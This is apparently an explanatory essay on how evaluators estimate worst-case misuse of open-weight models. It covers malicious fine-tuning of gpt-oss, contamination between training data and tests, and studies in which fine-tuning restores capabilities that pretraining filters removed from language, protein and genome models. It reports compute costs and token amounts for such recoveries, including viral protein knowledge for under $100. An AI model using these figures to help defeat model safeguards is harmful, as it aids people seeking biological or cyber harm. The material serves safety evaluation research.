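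Gpt-oss appeared to be an advance over other open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench, the test designed to avoid published material. Both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did better than all three of the other models, and the differences were statistically significant. The original gpt-oss scored 23.0% and the other models scored between 16.7% and 18.4%, according to the summary of Wallace and colleagues' conference paper.

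One explanation is that the rivals' training data included more of the published material behind ProtocolQA, which would inflate their scores on that test. But gpt-oss had no such lead on the two Gryphon tests, even though OpenAI describes the multiple-choice one as unpublished. gpt-oss may be better at the kind of troubleshooting in the new test. Giving the rivals the same fine-tuning and browser might also have narrowed the gap.

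Even a reliable comparison with existing models would not settle whether gpt-oss was safe to release. Wallace and colleagues note that a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so they recommend also considering a model's absolute capability.

That judgment depends on OpenAI's thresholds, which outsiders couldn't examine. METR recommended clear criteria for High capability, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR considered this recommendation only partly addressed.

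METR's review was also limited to changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess the decision to release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account that METR published. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, though it says its conclusions did not change.

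### The conference version and later tests

The study appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Its abstract has the same comparisons as the 2025 version but a different ending. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They now write that the results led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

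By then, o3's results no longer showed what the most capable models could do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the strongest of them scored 68% on World-Class Biology, a test of rare specialist knowledge. The fine-tuned gpt-oss had scored about 48% on the same test. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the level above High.

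Wallace and colleagues used o3 to create faulty protocols and a precursor of o3 to produce examples of solved CTFs. An attacker with a stronger model could create better training data, if that model's safeguards allowed it, and might then be able to do more with the same gpt-oss weights. The 2025 scores are therefore estimates for an attacker with that year's tools.

Among developers of later open-weight models, only Thinking Machines Lab appears to have reported a comparable test, for its model Inkling. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues argued that no open-weight model should be released without such a test.

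Outside researchers can run these tests too once the weights are public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) applies malicious fine-tuning to models trained on biological sequences instead of text. The researchers check whether the fine-tuned models do well on sequences that were not in the fine-tuning data, and how little training an attacker would need.

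## When does leaving material out make the estimate too low?

The surest way to keep fine-tuning data from contaminating a test is broad exclusion, which means removing the test's whole subject from the data. The case against it runs as follows:

1. A worst-case evaluation should estimate the most that a specified attacker could get out of the model.
2. The attacker can train on anything they can obtain, including published tests and the papers behind them.
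3. Training on this material makes the model more useful for an attack.
4. An evaluator who leaves the material out will therefore underestimate the danger.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but they fit some kinds of material much better than others.

### What an attacker wants and can obtain

Estimating the attacker's best result is the right aim for a release that nobody can undo. Wallace and colleagues say they were looking for "the ceiling for adversarial misuse" of gpt-oss. But a training example that raises the test score without making the attack easier shouldn't raise the estimate, because an attacker doesn't need a good test score.

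Attackers can easily get published tests and many of the papers behind WMDP-Bio. But if a test is withheld and attackers can't get its questions, leaving those questions out of training doesn't make the evaluation less realistic.

Specialist training data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and suggest that good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether this would hold attackers back much.

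An evaluator may also have better data than the attacker. Wallace and colleagues think building some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice probably has. Training on such data is realistic for a well-equipped attacker, but it leads to an overestimate of what a novice could do alone.

### Does learning the test help with a real task?

The weakest premise is that training on a test makes a model more useful for an attack. The answers to multiple-choice questions help very little. Learning the answer to the chromatography question gives a model one of the thousands of facts that a laboratory worker uses. The answers to WMDP-Bio should be even less useful to an attacker, because its writers avoided dangerous information.

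Worked solutions can teach a model methods that work on other problems. After Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of simple programming problems, the model also improved on a different programming test. A published CTF solution could likewise teach a model a technique that works on real software.

In the gpt-oss study, training on easier CTFs barely helped the model with harder hacking tasks. A model with less earlier practice at multistep tasks could benefit more.

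Training on a test may also teach a model a pattern that is useless outside the test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that simple statistics, such as sequence length, are enough to solve some tests for models of biological sequences. A model could learn to use these statistics from the test items without learning any biology that would help an attacker.

There is therefore a strong case for keeping textbooks, source papers and practice problems in the training data, but a weak one for keeping the test items themselves. An evaluator can also train on public tests, as an attacker might, and measure capability on other tests. Wallace and colleagues did this with biology questions from GPQA and WMDP.

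Broad exclusion has advantages too. If a model scores well after fine-tuning on data unrelated to the test, that data can't have supplied the answers, though the pretraining data might have. The evaluator also avoids assembling a collection that would help an attacker if it leaked. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the material they had filtered out of their pretraining data, as a precaution.

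### Which way the error runs

Whether it is worse to include too much or too little depends partly on the result. The score that attainable capability would earn is

**measured score − inflation + shortfall.**

Suppose the threshold is 60 and a model scores 52. If contamination added nothing to the score, an attacker's training would have to beat the evaluators' by 8 points for the model to reach the threshold. If contamination added 5 points, it would have to beat theirs by 13. For a given score and quality of training, contamination therefore strengthens a finding that the model is below the threshold.

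If the model scores 64 instead, inflation of just over 4 points could explain why it crossed the threshold. This weakens the evidence that the model is dangerous, unless the evaluator can show that the inflation was smaller or that an attacker could train the model better.

| Fine-tuning data | Model scores below the threshold | Model scores above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Includes related material, so the score may be too high | Stronger evidence of safety | Weaker evidence of danger |
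| Excludes related material, so the score may be too low | Weaker evidence of safety | Stronger evidence of danger |

This applies to OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss did not reach High capability. Any inflation of the score would strengthen that finding, but the score could still be too low if the missing training mattered more. For example, if an attacker's training would have added 20 points and contamination inflated the score by only 5, the reported score would not be a safe upper limit.

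Contamination can also make an estimate too low by affecting which version of a model the evaluator keeps. In the hypothetical example below, the validation set has leaked into the training data but the final test has not.

| Version of the model | Validation score without the leak | Validation score with the leak | Final test score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After 1,000 steps | 48 | 52 | 48 |
| After 3,000 steps | 41 | 55 | 41 |

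By 3,000 steps, the model has memorized much of the validation set and become worse at everything else. The evaluator keeps this version because its validation score is 55, up from 52 for the earlier version, and then reports its score of 41 on the final test. An attacker who kept the earlier version would have a model that scores 48 on that test. If the threshold for danger is 45, the leak has caused the evaluator to report a score below the threshold when the model can exceed it.

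The evaluator may not notice during training that a model is memorizing leaked test items. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that training error falls and benchmark accuracy rises whether the model is memorizing these items or learning something useful. Telling the two apart requires a separate check, such as questions written after the evaluator has collected the training data.

Contamination also distorts comparisons between models if only one of them has trained on test items. Giving both models the same contaminated training doesn't make the comparison fair, because some models gain more from leaked items than others. In Dekoninck and colleagues' experiment, Mistral 7B scored well below Phi-3-small on the leaked items before the contaminated training and well above it afterwards.

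### Teaching a language model an excluded subject

The more easily an attacker could teach a subject to the model, the more an evaluator underestimates the model's dangerous capabilities by leaving that subject out of the fine-tuning data. O'Brien and colleagues tested how easily a subject can be taught to language models that learned little about it in pretraining.

They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each. To build the filter, they had another language model list technical terms from papers in the WMDP-Bio forget corpus, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The stronger of their two filters removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining.

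They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the forget corpus for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Two of the four attacks adjusted all of the model's parameters, and the other two trained only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute. Mixing in ordinary text did not make the attack more effective.

The filtered models still had little of the tested knowledge after this training. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only by safeguards added after pretraining.

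A stronger attack might have succeeded. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many, and that anyone who can run 100 could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They also combined fine-tuning with a prompt containing the abstract that answered each question, and this combination defeated every safeguard they tested. An evaluator who leaves the subject out of the fine-tuning data and gives the model no way to look it up could therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker could do.

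### Restoring viral data to protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting hidden letters in these strings. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and other organizations tested whether an attacker could restore viral knowledge to such models (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Some were trained on all the available proteins and others on data without viral proteins. The narrowest filter removed about 0.1% of the sequences and the widest 4.8%.

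Maiwald and colleagues tested how well each model predicted hidden amino acids in proteins it had not trained on. They also had the models rank mutations by their effects and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. Filtering made the larger models worse at both tasks for viral proteins but had little effect on their performance for other proteins.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 434,907 viral sequences that they had excluded from pretraining. They counted a model as recovered once it did as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The largest model recovered at predicting amino acids after the equivalent of 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, at a cost of $47 to $79. It recovered at ranking mutations for about $16 to $23 at the same hourly rate. The smallest models had already recovered at predicting amino acids by the first check.

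These prices don't include finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so they can't tell how much the results vary between training runs. The tests also measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

The attack's fine-tuning data may have been slightly contaminated. Maiwald and colleagues removed 9,766 close relatives of test sequences from the unfiltered models' data after they had built the filtered datasets. The dataset sizes in their paper suggest that these relatives stayed in the fine-tuning data. If so, the fine-tuned models were trained on relatives that the unfiltered models were not trained on, and the study slightly understates how hard it is to recover the capability. However, they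 also report dropping test sequences that were nearly the same as training sequences, which may have prevented this. The models also recovered on the mutation-ranking test, which did not use the held-out test sequences.

The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. According to the institute, developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason for publishing a model's weights. A developer that makes this argument should test what happens when someone trains the model on the removed data, because fine-tuning on other subjects is weak evidence of that.

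### Why the two studies had different results

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning data | 24,453 papers | 434,907 viral sequences |
| Amount of fine-tuning | 305 million tokens | Up to 1.31 billion tokens |
| Main test | Questions about biology | Predicting amino acids and ranking mutations |
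| Result | Scores stayed low | Models matched the unfiltered ones |

Step counts are a misleading measure of how much training each attack involved. Maiwald and colleagues used at most 5,000 steps, half as many as O'Brien and colleagues, but each step covered at least eight times as many tokens. Their largest model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to recover on predicting amino acids. Had they stopped at 305 million, they would have reported that it had not fully recovered on that task. It needed only about 260 to 390 million to recover on ranking mutations. The comparison is rough, because a token in a protein model is usually a single amino acid, while a token in a language model is a word or part of one.

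The protein researchers also put back exactly what they had taken out, at least for the models trained without viral proteins. O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed roughly 35 million documents from the main phase of pretraining, many of them harmless, but their attack supplied fewer than 25,000 papers. An attacker with more of the missing text might have done better.

The tests also differ in how closely they match the training. Fine-tuning a protein model on viral sequences directly trains it to predict amino acids in other viral sequences. A language model trained on research papers has to use what it learned to answer questions, which may take more training. Viral proteins in the same family also share patterns, so learning about some helps with others, while separate facts in biology papers may have less in common.

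No experiment has separated these explanations. Casper and colleagues, writing before the protein study, thought that filtering out a whole scientific field might give longer-lasting protection than filtering out a narrow topic. The protein results don't fit this idea well, because the models recovered easily even after the researchers had removed every viral protein and its close relatives.

The computing cost doesn't explain the difference either. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. They also write that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. But O'Brien and colleagues' run of that size did not reverse it, so nobody knows what a successful attack would have cost.

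### How much related data can substitute for the excluded data

If a model can learn an excluded topic from closely related material, leaving the topic out barely lowers the estimate. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* tested this with Evo 2, a genome model with 7 billion parameters whose developers had left many viruses out of its pretraining data. The researchers fine-tuned it on all but one species in a viral genus, a group of closely related species. Within 50 steps, it predicted the missing species' sequences about as well as harmless sequences from its pretraining data. This took less than one hour on an H100 GPU.

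Leaving out a whole genus made much more difference. In one viral family, 1,000 steps of training on the other genera reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a sequence, by only about 20%. In another family, 2,000 steps brought no significant improvement. An evaluator who excluded the genus could conclude that the model had little capability with it, even if an attacker could increase that capability by training on the missing sequences. The experiment did not include a run with those sequences added, so it can't show how much the evaluator would underestimate the capability.

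Two exclusions that look equally broad may therefore have very different effects. For a chromatography problem, removing one page about ink would hardly matter if ten other pages explain that water carries dissolved substances, but removing everything about solubility could leave the model unable to solve it.

### Three training runs to bracket the answer

An evaluator can measure the effect of leaving material out by fine-tuning the same model three times. Each run should use the same method and number of tokens, with unrelated text replacing whatever the evaluator removes. The scores below are invented.

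| Run | Fine-tuning data in the chromatography example | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Broad exclusion | Nothing about chromatography | 41 |
| Narrow exclusion | Chromatography texts, but no test questions or close copies | 49 |
| Test items included | The same texts, plus the test questions and answers | 66 |

The related material raised the score by 8 points, the gap between broad and narrow exclusion. Some of this gain may be knowledge an attacker could use, and some may come from source documents or habits that the test shares with the training data. To distinguish the two, the evaluator can give both models an independent test of the same subject. If the gap largely disappears on that test, most of the 8 points were probably inflation. If it remains, broad exclusion made the estimate too low.

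The 17-point gap between narrow exclusion and including the test items shows how much a complete leak could raise the score. An accidental leak of a few items would usually raise it less. The run that includes the test items also helps check whether the training worked. If the model doesn't improve even on items it has trained on, it may already have known most of the answers, or the training may have been too weak to teach it anything. Weak training would cast doubt on the other two scores as well.

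How much the gaps matter depends on the threshold:

- With a threshold of 70, all three versions fall below it, so the choice of data doesn't change the result.
- With a threshold of 60, only the version that trained on the test items crosses it, which is poor evidence of danger.
- With a threshold of 45, the result depends on whether the 8 points from related material represent real capability.
- With a threshold of 40, even the version without related material crosses it, though only by a point.

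Repeated runs would show how much of each gap is chance. Attainable capability could still lie outside the range, because the range covers only the effect of including or excluding data in fine-tuning. All three scores would be too low if an attacker had a better training method or better tools, and all three could be too high if the original model had memorized the test during pretraining.

No one appears to have published all three runs for a dangerous-capability test. O'Brien and colleagues came close to the first two. They fine-tuned models on general multiple-choice questions without the blocked biology terms, which added about 2 points, and separately on the forget corpus. But the general questions amounted to about 36 million tokens and the forget corpus to 305 million, so the difference between the results combines the effects of subject, format and quantity. None of their runs included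 the test questions.

Maiwald and colleagues compared broad and narrow exclusion more directly. They fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory measurements of mutations, then tested it on other viral measurements. Training on both viral and non-viral measurements closed 82% of the model's gap to the unfiltered model, while training on only non-viral measurements closed 63%. On a further 16 sets of viral measurements unrelated to the fine-tuning data, the figures were 51% and 33%. Leaving out the viral measurements therefore made the model look less capable, though it still improved considerably. The difference was almost the same on the unrelated sets, which suggests that the model learned something from the viral measurements that was useful beyond the original test.

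Experiments on general tests, such as those by Dekoninck and colleagues, compare models trained with and without leaked test items, but they do not vary how much of the surrounding subject is excluded from the training data.

All three versions would be affordable for a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues', even with several repeats, at about $50 a run. Tripling a study on the scale of OpenAI's would cost far more. An evaluator could instead compare the versions on a smaller model from the same family, such as gpt-oss-20b, and use the results to decide what to exclude when training the larger one. The gaps might differ between the two models, so the evaluator shouldn't use them to correct the larger model's score.

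## How should training material and test items be divided?

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model before testing it must decide what to keep out of the training data, and that choice determines what the score means. The evaluator can exclude only the test questions, or everything from the same document, hacking competition or family of viruses.

Suppose a chromatography test has 60 questions, three on each of 20 laboratory protocols. If the evaluator trains a model on a random half of the questions and tests it on the rest, about three-quarters of the test questions will share a protocol with at least one training question. The score measures how well the model answers new questions about familiar protocols. If the evaluator instead trains the model on the questions from ten protocols and tests it on those from the other ten, the score measures how well it handles unfamiliar protocols. Both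 scores would be correct, even if the model scored 70% on the first test and 50% on the second.

| Unit kept out of training | Leak it stops | Leak it lets through | Useful training it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | The test question and its answer | Rewordings, and other questions from the same page | Almost none |
| Source document | The page behind the question | The same fact in other documents | Pages an attacker could read |
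| Fact | Any text that states or implies the tested fact | Test-taking habits and general skills | Much of the literature on the subject |
| Protocol | Other questions about the same procedure | Similar procedures from other laboratories | Published versions of the procedure |
| Competition | Other challenges and solutions from the same event | Authors who write for several events | Solutions an attacker could study |
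| Software vulnerability | Other tasks and reports about the same flaw | Similar flaws in other programs | Public advice on exploiting or fixing the flaw |
| Biological sequence family | Close relatives of the test sequences | Patterns shared with distant relatives | The relatives that would teach the model most |
| Date | Anything published about the item before the cutoff | New questions built from old material | The newest material |

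Some of these divisions depend on records that may not exist, such as a list of the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. Dividing by protocol requires deciding when two protocols count as the same, since laboratories often copy a procedure and change a quantity or a waiting time. OpenAI largely avoided this problem in TroubleshootingBench by using protocols that were not online.

The best unit also depends on what the attacker would do. An attacker who follows a published procedure can train the model on it, so a test of unfamiliar procedures could understate the danger. The evaluator can then keep published procedures in the training data but remove every question written about them. The evaluator should choose these procedures without looking at the test.

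### Facts that cannot be inferred from one another

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) divided their data by fact to test whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only makes it harder to reach. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth.

The design works only if the facts are independent. Learning that the arcade game Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help a model work out that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975. If training on the first fact after unlearning lets the model recall the second again, the model must have kept that knowledge through the unlearning.

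Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions. One asked for the years of twentieth-century events, one came from MMLU, one was a reduced version of WMDP, and one asked for the birth years of invented people. For each set, they trained on 628 questions and tested on 157, then repeated the experiment with a different fifth held out.

They tried three unlearning methods. For knowledge the model had acquired in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This percentage is inflated because both accuracies include lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, an unlearned model that recovered 88% of that would score about 53%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered 28 of the 35 points above chance,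 or about 80%.

To check whether the invented birthdays were independent of one another, Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen any of them and fine-tuned it on four-fifths of the set. Its best score on the remaining fifth was 31.2%, not far above chance, so training on some birthdays gave little or no help with the others.

A small mistake in the division can change the result. In an earlier version of the study, a few invented names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and fine-tuning seemed to recover the unlearned information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them. With the corrected data, fine-tuning could no longer recover most of the information after two of the three unlearning methods.

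An evaluator of dangerous capabilities could fine-tune a model on one set of facts and test it on an independent set to separate what fine-tuning teaches the model from what it brings out. If the score rises, the model didn't learn the tested facts from the training data. It may have stopped refusing, become used to the format, or regained access to knowledge it already had.

But the model could also have learned a shortcut that works on both sets, such as preferring long options in WMDP, and the birthday check doesn't rule this out. An evaluator could test for this by applying the same fine-tuning to a model with little knowledge of the subject, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. If that model's score rises too, the gain probably doesn't come from hidden knowledge.

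The scores may also be slightly too high because Deeb and Roger used the test facts to choose the learning rate and the best of six passes through the data. Their main result compares two fine-tuned models, so part of this bias should cancel out.

The design can't show how much an attacker could teach the model, because it deliberately excludes training that would help with the tested facts. It also doesn't suit skills. Programming, for instance, doesn't break down into independent pieces, and Deeb and Roger say such a test would be hard to build for it. A low score also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Each fact could be hidden in a different way, and training on some facts would then not uncover the others.

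Making the questions independent also means discarding many of them. Deeb and Roger made their reduced WMDP from 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. They removed questions that tested a skill and questions whose wording was too similar to another's, including two that asked about the same program in the same model of car. This left 785 questions. They acknowledge that most of the removed questions were false alarms, but a looser filter would have missed more related pairs.

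### Related biological sequences

Random division is especially misleading for biological sequences, because many descend from a common ancestor and still share most of their letters. A database may hold thousands of sequences from one virus that differ in only a few places. If an evaluator puts a random tenth of them in the test and trains the model on the rest, the model will have seen near-copies of almost every test sequence.

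*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests whose data include about 10.2 million distinct sequences from 1,795 virus species, or about 5,700 per species on average. Only exact duplicates had been removed, so a random split would have put close relatives in both the training and test sets.

Some experiments therefore held out whole species, and others held out whole genera. Evo 2 quickly learned to predict a held-out species but not a held-out genus, so dividing these viruses by species leaves the test items with little independence from the training material. An evaluator can run a similar pilot to find out how wide the held-out group needs to be.

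Such a division can fail when labels are missing. In one of the two viral families, the researchers discarded every sequence without a genus label, since some could have belonged to the held-out genus.

Other parts of BioRiskEval used looser divisions. In one test, Evo 2 had to rank mutations in viral proteins by their effects. The researchers fine-tuned it on the longest sequence from each species, without holding any species out. The average correlation between its rankings and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 is a perfect match. That was close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data.

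The training data probably included the tested viruses or close relatives. This overlap is realistic for an attacker interested in known viruses, who can download the same sequences. But the test results are weak evidence of how well the model would handle a virus unlike any in its training data.

The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a measurement from a model's internal activity. They trained one probe on 400 mutations from each of 14 datasets and tested it mostly on other mutations from the same datasets, so it could learn something about each protein before the test. On Evo 2 without fine-tuning, the probe reached a correlation of 0.159.

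They ran the same procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2's result was 52.8% higher, which implies that Llama's was about 0.104. Llama therefore reached roughly two-thirds of Evo 2's score without that training. The comparison is more informative than Evo 2's score alone because both models benefited from the same loose division.

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) also fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that its developers had excluded. They collected genomes of harmful human-infecting viruses and kept only the longest from each group that was more than 99% identical. That left 122 genomes, and they used 110 for training and 12 for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on viruses that infect bacteria.

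Their grouping kept nearly identical genomes from being split between the training and test sets, but two genomes that were 98% identical could still have ended up in different sets. They also balanced the test set to include viral families similar to those in the training set. The test therefore measured how well the model predicted new members of familiar families.

The table gives the median perplexity (lower is better). A model that guessed randomly among the four letters of DNA would have a perplexity of 4.

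| Version of Evo 2 | 110 training genomes | 12 test genomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The model improved six times as much on the training genomes as on the test genomes. An evaluator who tested it on the training genomes would have greatly overestimated what it had learned about other genomes. Even the smaller improvement is uncertain, because the difference from the control on the 12 test genomes was not statistically significant.

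Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which mutations would help a virus evade antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. The one fine-tuned on human-infecting viruses scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other two did no better than chance, and a specialized tool scored 0.8.

This is some evidence that the training carried over to an unfamiliar virus, though the effect was small. Maiwald and colleagues point out that the study can't show how much of the lost capability returned, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. In their own study of protein models, they removed training sequences related to the test sequences.

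### Hacking competitions and software flaws

CTF challenges leak mainly through the write-ups that participants publish after a competition. One organizer may base several challenges on the same idea, so a write-up of one can help solve another.

Two training sets from largely the same researchers dealt with this differently. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divided its material by competition, excluding write-ups from competitions that appeared in its tests. With each remaining write-up as a guide, one language model played a contestant and another imitated the computer's responses. Runs that found the correct flag and passed other checks became training examples.

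Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, separated training material from test items by challenge instead. They took working challenges from a public archive and removed three by hand because the tests also contained them. Other challenges from the same competitions may have remained in the training material.

Both teams fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and used three tests. InterCode-CTF has challenges for high-school students, NYU CTF Bench for university students, and Cybench for professionals.

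| | Before fine-tuning | Cyber-Zero | CTF-Dojo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Source material | – | 6,188 write-ups | 658 challenges |
| Competitions | – | 543 | 50 |
| Years | – | 2017–2025 | 2011–2025 |
| Training examples | – | 9,464 | 486 |
| InterCode-CTF (91 challenges) | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench (192) | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench (40) | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All challenges | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

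The Cyber-Zero gain is good evidence that training on some competitions helps with others. The gain can't be due to fine-tuning on write-ups from the tested competitions, though familiar techniques and authors may have contributed.

CTF-Dojo's looser division didn't produce higher scores overall than Cyber-Zero's, but this doesn't show that it was harmless, because the two training sets differ in content and Cyber-Zero has almost 20 times as many examples. It would be fairer to train the model on CTF-Dojo twice, once with every tested competition removed, using the same number of examples each time.

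CTF-Dojo also used a new flag for each run when a challenge generates its flag at startup, so memorizing a flag was useless. A test can do the same. This stops a model from reciting the flag, but it can still remember how to find it.

Dividing by competition excludes some write-ups from the training material even though an attacker could study them. The evaluator also has to decide whether last year's edition of a competition counts as the same competition. Removing every edition prevents the model from learning the organizers' habits, but for a long-running competition it also removes a lot of training material.

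For tests based on real software, the vulnerability is often a better unit for dividing the data. The same flaw can appear in several versions of a program, or in different products that copied the same code. If one version is in the training data and another is in the test, the model may only have to repeat an attack from training.

Removing everything about a flaw from the training material, including the public warning and the code that fixes it, makes the test a better measure of whether the model can find new flaws. But many attackers read public warnings and exploit known flaws in systems whose owners haven't installed the fix. The evaluator should estimate that danger with a separate test in which the model can use these warnings, because one score can't represent both kinds of attack.

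### Dividing by date

The divisions described so far control only the fine-tuning data. An open-weight model's pretraining data may also include the test, and an outside evaluator usually can't inspect that data. A test avoids this problem if it is newer than all the data used to train the model, including the fine-tuning data.

Neither hacking training set was divided by date. Both contain material from as late as 2025, but the challenges in NYU CTF Bench and Cybench date from 2017 to 2024. A write-up from a later competition may reuse or explain a technique from an earlier one.

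Lee and colleagues tested models during live competitions, before organizers or participants had published solutions, which is the strictest possible division by date. All their models shared one team account, and their software submitted only the first correct flag for each challenge, so the experiment barely affected the scoreboard.

All three models did worse on the live challenges than on the older ones, but their ranking stayed the same, with GPT-4.1 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If this held generally, evaluators could still use old challenges to rank models, but the scores would be too high to compare with a fixed threshold.

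The evidence for a stable ranking is weak, however. Lee and colleagues tested each model with two sets of hacking software, and three of the six combinations tied at 5.11% in the live competitions. The live scores may also have been lower because the challenges were harder. A live competition's scoreboard shows how many human teams solved each challenge. An evaluator could therefore account for difficulty by comparing models' scores on old and new challenges that similar shares of teams had solved, if the teams were of similar strength.

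A recently written test item may still have old content, such as a protocol from an old manual or a reworked challenge. A test also stops being recent once developers train on data collected after its release. And a strict cutoff keeps the newest papers and write-ups out of the training data, though an attacker could add them after the model's release.

### Withheld test sets

A withheld test set can protect against contamination for longer than a new public test, but someone has to write it and keep it secret. If the developer does both, the staff who assemble the training data should have no access to the questions, and the experts who write the questions shouldn't write training material. The second rule is easy to break. In OpenAI's work with Gryphon Scientific, for example, Gryphon contributed to both the training data and the tests.

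An outside organization such as SecureBio can hold the test instead. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. But if the organization tests a closed model through the developer's API, the questions pass through the developer's servers. With an open-weight model, the organization can run the test on its own machines without sending the questions to anyone. Before release, the developer would have to share the weights or agree with the organization on a secure place to run the test.

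Outside researchers can't check the quality of a fully secret test, so one compromise is to publish part of it. LAB-Bench published about 80% of its questions and withheld the rest. Other researchers can check the public questions for errors. If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on the withheld ones, it may have trained on the public ones.

Comparing scores on the public and private questions can miss a large leak when the private set is small. LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA has 108 public questions, so about 27 should be private. For a model that scores around 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 11 points, so even a 20-point gap could be due to chance. The private questions also share authors and sources with the public ones, so training on the public set could raise both scores and hide the leak.

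Withheld tests become less reliable with use. Each time a developer sees a score and changes the training in response, some information about the test influences the next model. The questions may also leak through server logs or examples in a published report. The test's holder can slow this by limiting the number of runs, reporting only overall scores and keeping some questions in reserve. Once too much information about the test has leaked, the holder can publish it and write a replacement.

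Live competitions avoid this problem because each set of challenges is new, but evaluators have only one chance to run the test. Lee and colleagues didn't have time to repeat their runs often enough to estimate the error reliably.

### Marker strings

Test creators who publish their questions often add a marker string, also called a canary string, which is a long random sequence of characters that is very unlikely to occur anywhere else. LAB-Bench includes one. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove every document that contains it, without having to recognize the questions.

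This works only if developers look for the string and it stays attached to the questions. Someone who copies a question into a forum or translates it will probably omit the string. An evaluator can also lose it when converting a downloaded test into training examples, if the conversion keeps only the question and answer. Developers should therefore search for the string before cleaning the data.

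Marker strings can also reveal a leak. If a model can complete the random string from its first few characters, it probably trained on a document that contained it. But that document may have been a web page discussing the string, so this doesn't prove that the model saw the questions. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on copies of the questions that didn't include it.

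The marker is meant only to keep the evaluator's own measurement uncontaminated, and an attacker can still ignore it and train on the test.

### What a small test costs

Strict division and secrecy both tend to make tests smaller, which makes their scores less precise. If a model answers *n* independent questions and gets a share *p* of them right, the standard error of its score is

**√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).**

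A score of 36% on 52 questions has a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 52), or nearly 7 points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 49%. A developer with a threshold of 40% couldn't tell from this result whether the model's true score was above or below the threshold.

TroubleshootingBench has three questions for each of its 52 protocols, or 156 in total. If these were independent, the standard error would fall to 3.8 points. But a model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three questions wrong. With *m* questions per protocol and a correlation of *r* between answers about the same protocol, the standard error grows by a factor of

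**√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).**

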